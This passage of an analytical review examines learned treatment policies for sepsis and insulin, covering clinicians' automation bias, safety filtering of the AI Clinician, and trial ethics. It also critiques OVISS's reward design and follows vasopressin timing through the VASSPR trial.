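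*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, makes all three less likely. Sepsis adds another difficulty because doctors disagree about the right dose even when nothing has gone wrong. A policy can improve on their care only by recommending something they would not have done, and doctors at the bedside may find it hard to tell whether an unexpected recommendation is valuable or dangerous.

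### Ruling out known hazards

Developers can make the clinician's task easier by removing some dangerous recommendations beforehand. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried this with the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used a safety engineering method that links each hazard in use to a requirement on the algorithm. They defined four hazardous decisions from expert opinion and earlier research, then counted how often clinicians in MIMIC-III had made them.

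| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mm Hg | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37% |

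The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than clinicians in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row was not significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records. Clinicians made one of the four hazardous decisions at about 2.2 percent of all recorded steps, compared with 2.0 percent for the original policy and 1.9 percent for the retrained one.

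The retrained policy therefore still recommended about 88 percent as many hazardous decisions as clinicians made. A filter like Zhang and Mi's would block them, but an absolute ban could also do harm, because some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need a high blood pressure. Clinicians tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. Some of their "hazardous" decisions may have been sensible, and if so, the comparison makes the policy look better than it is.

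Festor and colleagues report that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. If survival and death still scored 100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, so these estimates are no more believable than those from the first AI Clinician study. The significance tests also treat recorded steps as independent, although many come from the same patient.

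All four hazards involve extreme doses. A policy could avoid all of them and still recommend a moderate dose that is wrong for the patient, and only the clinician could catch that error.

### The AI Clinician in British hospitals

Two studies, XP1 and XP2, were designed to test the AI Clinician with doctors in London. *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, Imperial College London's registration for XP1, describes a shadow-mode study with a target of 15 participants, in which off-duty intensive care doctors would review batches of patient data.

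Each reviewer would state a fluid and vasopressor dose, see the AI Clinician's dose and then state a dose again. They would also rate the system's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study would also record missing data, delays and crashes. It excluded patients who were not receiving full active care, so the test leaves out decisions to withdraw treatment, although the policy learned from records that include them.

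Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next stage, running the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. The study aimed to recruit 64 doctors and patients in total. Doctors would say whether the suggested dose seemed right, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. XP2 had no randomised comparison group. It was meant to test whether a large randomised trial would be feasible.

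No results from either study appear to be public. XP1 began in March 2022 and was due to finish in August 2024, but Syfrah (2022), a website that reproduces trial registrations, shows no update after October 2023, when only one of the two hospital groups was recruiting. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023, and its entry was last updated on the planned first day (Syfrah, 2023). The registrations do not establish that either study finished, so the best evidence on how doctors respond to such advice comes from experiments with invented or past patients.

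### How far advice moves a dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients each. For some patients, the doctors saw no advice. For others, they saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation listing the most influential patient measurements.

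| Information shown | Average difference in fluid dose (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences from the doses that doctors chose without advice were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that AI advice was more influential, but the reported tests compare each source with no advice, not with each other. A gap of 20 millilitres per hour between the two sources could be due to chance.

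Adding an explanation made little difference to how closely doctors followed the advice. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so asking doctors whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them. Neither experience nor enthusiasm for AI clearly predicted how closely a doctor followed the advice. Because nobody knew the correct doses, the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it was beneficial.

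Clinicians also use recommendations in ways that a count of accepted ones does not capture. In an earlier study reported in HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a version of the AI Clinician on four simulated cases. Some ignored the advice and some relied on it. Others weighed it against their own view or followed only part of it, for example by taking the fluid advice but choosing their own vasopressor dose.

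### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Several of the same researchers then tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were for extreme under- or overdoses.

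Doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract's figure of 92 percent for unsafe recommendations also includes requests for a senior colleague's opinion, which assumes that the colleague would have been available and rejected the recommendation. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70 percent compared with 28 percent), so the safeguard depends partly on staffing.

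Patients still face considerable risk over a whole stay if doctors stop 83 percent of unsafe recommendations. If a policy gave unsafe advice at 1 percent of decisions, about 18 percent of patients would receive at least one unsafe recommendation over 20 decisions. If doctors independently stopped 83 percent of these recommendations, about 3 percent of patients would still get an unsafe dose. Doctors would also stop 29 percent of the safe recommendations, so about 97 percent of those they stopped would be safe, and patients would lose any benefit from them.

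Doctors can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this as

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who starts at a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but unsafe recommendations were further from the doctors' own doses, so the same score meant a larger change. Vasopressor doses shifted on average by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

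The researchers also tested whether doctors would still overrule the system under social pressure. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted an unsafe recommendation they had first stopped.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The four explanations beside it received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The doctors did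 not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often either. They seem to have noticed that the dose was odd without investigating why the system had recommended it.

Conditions in the simulation were favourable for catching errors. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of all recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors were under no time pressure. They had already committed to a dose, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop the machine. Busy doctors using a real system that is usually right would have much less reason to be suspicious.

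### Mistakes that look plausible

Doctors do much worse when wrong advice looks reasonable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 percent when it was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

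The effect on treatment choices is smaller. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers simulated the recommendations so that two thirds were correct.

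| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect | 0.299 |
| Incorrect, with patient features as an explanation | 0.262 |

Correct advice raised the score by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, while incorrect advice lowered it by a statistically significant 0.058. Taking these figures at face value, advice would have to be right about 68 percent of the time for its gains to offset its losses. The advice in the experiment was right two thirds of the time, and the average score was almost the same with advice (0.356) as without it (0.357). The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667. Giving clinicians the final say therefore lost most of the benefit of correct advice and still allowed incorrect advice to lower the score.

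The explanation that listed features of the patient's history did not help clinicians spot incorrect recommendations, and they scored lowest when it accompanied one. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity, but they chose less accurately and were more confident in their choices.

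More recent trials used language models, whose fluent answers may be especially persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

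Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 percent in the error-free group and 73.3 percent in the group given some flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases without errors and the physicians who did not look at the advice. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors lowered scores only for those physicians, and only in the flawed cases, their scores in those cases fell by about 40 points (14 / (0.5 × 0.7)). However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because good advice raised the error-free group's scores.

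### Offering a set of treatments

A single recommendation invites a doctor to say yes or no. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), Tang, Modi and colleagues instead propose a *set-valued policy*, which offers every treatment whose value is close to the best:

recommended set in state s = all treatments a with Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × (the highest Q-value in s)

If four treatments have estimated survival rates of 80, 78, 77 and 60 percent and ζ is 0.05, the cut-off is 76 percent and the doctor sees the first three. The doctor can then choose among them using information the algorithm lacks, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

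If a doctor gave up 5 percent of the remaining value at each of 20 steps in a hospital stay, only 36 percent of the original value would be left (0.95²⁰). Tang and colleagues therefore calculate Q-values assuming that the doctor will later choose the worst treatments the set allows. They tested the method in simulations and on patient records, but did not test how it affects doctors' decisions. If the Q-values are wrong, the set may contain a harmful treatment or leave out the best one.

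Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with doctors in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They randomised 228 American critical care physicians to see a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician treated four to six difficult sepsis cases based on real patients, and saw no advice for one randomly chosen case. A panel of five specialists had already rated all 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case without seeing the advice.

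The advice came from a model that finds the 100 most similar past cases and ranks 12 treatments by the death rate among patients who received each one. Each treatment has about eight cases on average, so chance can affect the ranking.

| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
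| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. None of the three groups differed significantly from unaided physicians, though the single-recommendation group came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077).

Showing physicians a set of treatment options more than doubled the share who chose one of those treatments, from 15.6 to 38.5 percent. The increase did not differ significantly between good and bad sets, so seeing a list of choices did not make physicians more critical. Some were frustrated to see conflicting options with similar confidence. But the sets in this experiment were often poor, and their options had not been shown to be nearly equivalent, so the result does not rule out a benefit from better sets.

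Physicians shown a single poor recommendation often chose a neighbouring treatment instead, for example the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring choices were top-rated far more often than choices further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that disagreeing with the system made physicians reconsider the case. Seven participants, five of whom had seen single recommendations, said the advice made them think harder. The study used only six cases, so the pattern may partly reflect how close the best treatments happened to be to the poor recommendations.

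### Knowing when to stay silent

Another approach, *learning to defer*, trains a system to give advice only where it is likely to help and otherwise leave the decision to the clinician. A common version compares the estimated value of the system's choice with that of the clinician's choice in each kind of case. By weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients, Sivaraman and colleagues' model policy scored 2.97 points higher than clinicians overall, but 1.43 points lower in cases where the plausible treatments differed widely. A deferring system would leave those cases to the clinician, although the 1.43-point gap was not significant.

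Their experiment also shows that comparing a model alone with unaided physicians can mislead. In the difficult cases, the model alone would have chosen a top-rated treatment 31.8 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for unaided physicians, so by that comparison it should have deferred. Yet physicians who saw its single recommendation reached 56.3 percent. If that gain is real, deferring would have deprived patients of the benefit of a second look. Deciding when a model should defer therefore requires an experiment that compares clinicians who receive its advice with clinicians who don't.

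There is little direct evidence for deferral in treatment decisions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* reports that humans and AI perform better together when a second model hides predictions that are likely to be poor. The study looked at emergency triage and simulated the human decisions, so it does not show how real clinicians would respond when advice is hidden, for instance whether they would trust the remaining advice too much.

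### Showing uncertainty and support

A system can instead give advice every time and indicate how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training. Each physician diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

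Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest evidence that a warning can reduce automation bias, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case light. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. Models trained on similar text or hospital records may all make the same mistake, and the light would then be green despite the error.

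When a policy is learned from records, a natural way to warn clinicians is to show how many similar patients received the recommended treatment. One of the interfaces in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* shows how often clinicians took each action in similar cases and whether they mostly agreed, but not the outcomes. This would reveal when a recommendation has little support, but it could also encourage doctors to choose the most common treatment.

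Doctors may not find such information useful either. One of the four explanations in the simulated ward showed the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation. The 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study rated its usefulness at 1.4 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. These ratings did not match where the doctors looked, so they are weak evidence about whether the examples affected the doctors' decisions.

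### When advice changes the next set of records

Once doctors use a system, the decisions they make with it enter the records researchers will use to evaluate it or train its successor. Suppose doctors used to give a low dose to 600 of 1,000 similar patients and a high dose to the other 400. A new system recommends the low dose, and they now give it to 950. Comparing the two doses with the same precision as before would take about five times as many patients, because only 50 of every 1,000 now receive the high dose.

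The 50 exceptions are also unlikely to be typical. If doctors override the advice mainly for patients who look unusually ill, a concordance analysis will make the system look beneficial even if its advice makes no difference, as may have happened with VentPilot.

Successful overrides can also hide how harmful a recommendation is. If doctors always stop it, the new records will contain no deaths from it. Good results would then come from the doctors and the system together, so a hospital could not infer from them what would happen if it let the system act alone or supervised it less closely.

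Clinicians' treatment choices may vary too little for their effects to show in medical records, even before a recommendation system is introduced. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, found that adding information about treatment did not significantly improve predictions of how severe a patient's sepsis would become, and they suggest this lack of variation as a possible explanation. Recommendations can reduce variation further. In the 2023 dosing experiment, doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than their usual one, but more varied when it was higher.

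Recording the doctor's intended dose before showing the advice, as in XP1's design and the simulated ward, captures the doctor's independent judgement. It does not show what would have happened under that dose, because the patient receives only the final one. Withholding advice at random for some decisions, as Sivaraman and colleagues did with their written cases, allows a fair comparison between care with and without it. With real patients, this means running a randomised trial, which the review *Precision medicine in sepsis* recommends for any AI treatment advice.

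## Trials on patients

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so some patients receive the one that turns out to be worse. Medicine accepts this only under conditions that limit the harm, and the same conditions apply to a learned treatment policy as to a new drug.

### Conditions for experimenting on people

The central condition for a trial on patients is *equipoise*, or genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that experts as a group must be uncertain, but each doctor need not be. A doctor who suspects that a drug works better when given early can therefore still enrol patients in a trial of its timing, as long as equally informed colleagues disagree.

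Equipoise limits which parts of a learned policy a trial can test, because researchers can randomise patients only where the policy's recommendation and the alternative are both defensible. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained, for example, recommended almost no treatment for the sickest patients, and no ethics board should let a trial follow that advice.

US rules let an ethics board waive the consent requirement if a study adds no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. A comparison of two doses that doctors already use can qualify.

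Trials in dangerous illnesses usually also have an independent monitoring board, which sees the results for each group during the trial and can recommend stopping. It cannot recommend stopping as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5 percent significance level, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If two treatments are equally good and the board checks five times, the chance that at least one check finds a difference at that level is about 14 percent. The Haybittle-Peto rule, a common remedy, requires a p-value below about 0.001 to stop at an early check.

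Strict stopping rules can harm patients in the trial. Suppose that halfway through, 165 of 500 patients have died on one treatment and 130 of 500 on the other. The p-value is about 0.015, so under such a rule the trial would continue, and half of the next patients would get the treatment that looks worse.

### The 1985 ECMO trial

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan were treating newborns with severe lung failure using extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They expected most such infants to die on conventional care, so they were reluctant to assign half of them to it in a trial.

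In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) used a "play-the-winner" design. It assigns treatments as if by drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The researchers add a ball for the treatment an infant received if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies.

The first infant received ECMO and survived, so there were then two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second received conventional care and died, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO. The remaining ten infants all received ECMO and survived, and each survival raised the odds further.

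The design protected the infants in the trial, but it left only one infant on conventional care to compare with the rest. If the two treatments had been equally good and one of the 12 infants was going to die anyway, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one on conventional care. The infant on conventional care might also have been sicker than the others. Even if conventional care saved half of such infants, a single patient given it would have a 50% chance of dying.

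Play-the-winner is a simple learning algorithm that can stop collecting evidence about a treatment after one bad result. Many later adaptive trials begin with equal randomisation or keep a minimum share of patients on each treatment.

A second American trial, which O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues published in 1989, assigned infants to conventional care or ECMO with equal odds until four had died in one group. By then, six of ten had survived on conventional care and all nine on ECMO. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived. If the treatments had been equally effective, all four early deaths would have fallen in the conventional group about 5 percent of the time. The trial was also controversial because the researchers asked for consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO.

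The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial settled the question in 1996 by randomising 185 infants in the ordinary way. Before discharge, 54 of the 92 infants in the conventional group died (59 percent), compared with 30 of the 93 in the ECMO group (32 percent). The trial's independent monitoring board recommended ending enrolment early. The Michigan doctors had been right about ECMO, but showing this convincingly took another 11 years and many more deaths in control groups.

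### Raising the dose in steps

When nobody knows what dose of a new drug is safe, researchers start low and increase it gradually. In a classic design for cancer drugs, three patients receive the same dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two or more patients at the same dose have severe side effects, the researchers stop increasing it.

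| True rate of severe side effects at this dose | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The design limits how many patients a bad dose can harm, but only if the harm appears before the next patients receive the drug. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Regulators now expect researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating others.

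Researchers could limit how far a learned policy's recommendations may depart from the clinician's own choice, and widen the limit in steps as results come in. These steps would take the place of dose increases in a drug trial, because a learned policy has no single dose to raise. In sepsis, each step would require a long wait, because a treatment's effect on survival may take weeks to appear.

### Insulin, where feedback is fast

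Reinforcement learning has come closest to bedside testing in insulin dosing. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) presents RL-DITR, a system that learns a model of how patients' blood glucose responds to insulin, then learns a dosing policy by trying doses on that model.

Its developers compared its doses with those of hospital doctors, asked experts to review the doses without knowing where they came from, and then used the system to treat 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The study had no comparison group, and glucose often falls in hospital anyway because patients get regular meals and closer attention. The study is evidence that the system can run safely enough for a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the system doses better than doctors.

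In a randomised trial that Ying and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, an AI insulin system was *noninferior* to physicians over five days. In a noninferiority trial, researchers set a margin beforehand for how much worse the new treatment may be, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. If the margin were 10 percentage points of time in the target glucose range, an interval from 3 points worse to 8 points better would meet the standard without showing that the system was better. It is unclear whether this system learned its doses by reinforcement learning, so the trial is evidence for AI-assisted dosing in general and not for that method.

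Glucose is well suited to such trials because staff can measure it within minutes and see most of the effect of rapid-acting insulin within a few hours. They can give more insulin if a dose is too small, and can usually correct too large a dose with sugar. Each patient also provides many readings, with seven finger-prick tests a day for five days giving 35, whereas a trial of survival gets one outcome per patient.

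Insulin errors can still do permanent harm, since a severe drop in glucose can cause brain damage or death. A short trial gives little evidence about how often such rare events happen. If none of 150 patients had a severe drop, the true rate could still be as high as 2 percent.

Better glucose readings also don't guarantee better survival. In the NICE-SUGAR trial (2009) of 6,104 intensive care patients, 27.5 percent of those assigned to tight glucose control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9 percent of those assigned to a looser target. A policy that learned to keep glucose as close to normal as possible might have scored well in a five-day trial and still increased deaths.

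### Vasopressin before the learned rule

Researchers have both a learned policy for vasopressin and a large randomised trial on a closely related question. Vasopressin is a hormone that tightens blood vessels through a different mechanism from norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine is not enough, but give no evidence-based dose at which to start.

An earlier trial, VASST, compared vasopressin plus norepinephrine with norepinephrine alone in 778 patients. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 35.4 percent of patients given vasopressin had died after 28 days, compared with 39.3 percent of those given norepinephrine alone. With groups of that size, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points higher mortality with vasopressin to 11 points lower, so the trial could not rule out a substantial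 benefit.

The review *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* reports a larger difference among patients with less severe shock, defined as a norepinephrine dose below 15 micrograms per minute. Their mortality was 26.5 percent with vasopressin and 35.7 percent without it (p = 0.05). This encouraged the idea that vasopressin works best early, but the test of whether its effect differed between mild and severe shock gave only weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.10).

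### OVISS

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start vasopressin. The study included 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained the rule on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

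The study divided up to 120 hours of care into one-hour steps. At each step, the algorithm had 14 regularly updated facts about the patient and could start vasopressin or not. In the outside hospitals, the algorithm would have used the drug far more often than clinicians did.

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
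| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA organ-failure score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (millimoles per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The medians in each column come from different groups of patients, because the rule would start the drug in many people who never received it. The one-hour gap in timing is therefore not the average delay for the same patient.

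The rule scored an estimated 31 reward points higher than clinicians under weighted importance sampling (95 percent interval, 15 to 52). At the California hospitals, the estimated difference was 15 points (interval, −48 to 129).

Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked hour by hour whether the doctor's action matched the rule, a form of concordance analysis. After adjustment for recorded differences, care that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91). It was also associated with lower odds of starting kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47), but had no association with mechanical ventilation.

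Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 338 (14 percent) started it in the hour the rule recommended. An hour also counted as a match if the rule did not recommend starting vasopressin and the doctor did not start it.

Some clinicians took the result as support for earlier treatment in general. In CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS shows that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier", but not that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. Her claim about timing is broader than the study supports, but much easier to test than the rule.

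### What the rule learned to reward

The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), a critique on a website that reviews intensive care research, sets out the reward:

- −20 points for death and +1 for each hour survived
- +1 for a fall in lactate over the next six hours
- +1 for bringing low blood pressure up to 65 mm Hg within four hours
- +3 for a fall in the SOFA score over the next six hours
- +1 for a lower norepinephrine dose within four hours.

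The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same for survival as one who dies there after 44 hours, because death subtracts 20 points (44 − 20 = 24). Even if the rule prevented every death, avoiding that penalty would add only about 8 points per patient, because 41 percent of the outside patients died. If the reported 31-point gain uses the same scale, most of it must come from hours in intensive care and short-term improvements.

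Several of these improvements are close to direct effects of the drug. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and the SOFA score counts the norepinephrine dose. If starting vasopressin raised blood pressure, reduced norepinephrine and lowered the SOFA score, it would earn 5 points, a quarter of the penalty for death, whether or not it helped the patient survive. This may partly explain why the rule recommends vasopressin for 87 percent of patients.

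The learning method may also have contributed. The Bottom Line notes that the researchers used fitted Q-iteration, which can choose treatments that no patient in a given state received, and that they did not penalise such choices. OVISS therefore lacked the pessimism that batch-constrained or conservative Q-learning would have provided.

Kalimouttou and colleagues report how the association with mortality changed when they varied their choices.

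| Analysis | Odds ratio for death with matching care | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Two-hour steps | not significant | |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | not significant | |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward 69 hours away counts half as much as an immediate one. With 0.95, the delay that halves a reward is about 14 hours. Neither discount factor is obviously right, nor is either step length, so a result that depends on these choices needs confirmation. The Pittsburgh analysis also used fewer patients, which by itself would widen the interval.

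The study's E-value was 1.46. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the calculation first takes the square root of the inverted odds ratio, which gives 1.11, and then

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it made matching care 1.46 times as likely and was also linked to a 1.46-fold lower risk of death. If both figures were only 1.27, the factor could still shift the interval enough to include no effect, making the result nonsignificant. The records did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. Both could plausibly affect survival and how a doctor uses vasopressors.

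Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding could have obscured the true effects and call for randomised trials before bedside use.

### VASSPR

VASSPR, a large trial of vasopressin timing, was already under way when OVISS appeared. It compared two strategies at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*.

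Under the lower-threshold strategy, nurses started vasopressin when a patient's other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Under the higher-threshold strategy, they waited until the dose reached 0.4. For a 70-kilogram patient, these thresholds are 7 and 28 micrograms per minute. Both strategies used the same vasopressin dose and were within the range of usual care.

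VASSPR was a *cluster-crossover* trial, meaning it randomised hospitals instead of individual patients and each hospital used both strategies in turn. Each hospital started with a randomly chosen strategy and switched every month. This made it possible to compare patients at the same hospital under both strategies, and it reduced the effect of seasonal changes. Patients who arrived just before a switch kept their original assignment.

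The trial enrolled every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock at a participating hospital. The researchers built the assigned threshold into the electronic order for vasopressin and made that order the default in the standard sepsis order sets. If the order was missing, an alert gave the option to add it. Doctors could still start vasopressin earlier or later, or not use it at all.

The planned main analysis was *intention-to-treat*, so it compared patients by the strategy assigned to their hospital, whether or not their doctors followed it. Unlike a concordance analysis, this preserves the fair comparison that randomisation creates, although it makes a treatment look less effective when doctors do not follow the assignment.

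An independent board checked safety every six months. In January 2025 it also ran the trial's only formal interim analysis of effectiveness, using a Haybittle-Peto rule, and recommended that the trial continue.

The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to *Sepsis*, a report by the news agency Europa Press, the trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025 and found no significant difference between the groups over 28 days. Survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin, but the researchers found that this did not significantly affect outcomes that matter to patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that earlier treatment did not improve mortality or other outcomes.

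Ithan Peltan, the lead investigator, told Europa Press that doctors already knew vasopressin can raise blood pressure, and that the trial tested when to add it. He concluded that it is safe to wait and see whether a patient gets worse before adding it. Waiting also spares some patients an expensive infusion they may not need.

### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

"No significant difference" can mean that two treatments are nearly equal or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. Peltan and colleagues originally expected 2,050 patients and 33 percent mortality under the higher threshold. Their trial would then have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 5.4 percentage points, to 27.6 percent.

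The trial enrolled almost twice as many patients. If the other assumptions held, it could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, and its 95 percent interval would extend about 3 points either side of the observed difference. If mortality was almost identical in the two groups, the result would rule out a benefit of much more than 3 points from the lower-threshold strategy. Europa Press does not give the percentages, so these figures are estimates of the trial's precision, not its reported interval.

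For comparison, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality by about 4.5 points, from 33 to 28.5 percent. This conversion is rough because OVISS measured odds hour by hour and compared matching with nonmatching care. But an effect of that size across all the trial's patients would probably have been visible.

The effect of vasopressin on individual patients could be larger than the difference between the two strategies, because the strategies often led to the same care. Peltan and colleagues expected that about 30 percent of patients would never reach a dose of 0.1 of other vasopressors, and so would not get vasopressin under either strategy. Patients whose dose rose rapidly past 0.4 would get it at nearly the same time under both. The strategies differed most for patients whose dose peaked between the two thresholds, who would get vasopressin only under the lower-threshold strategy.

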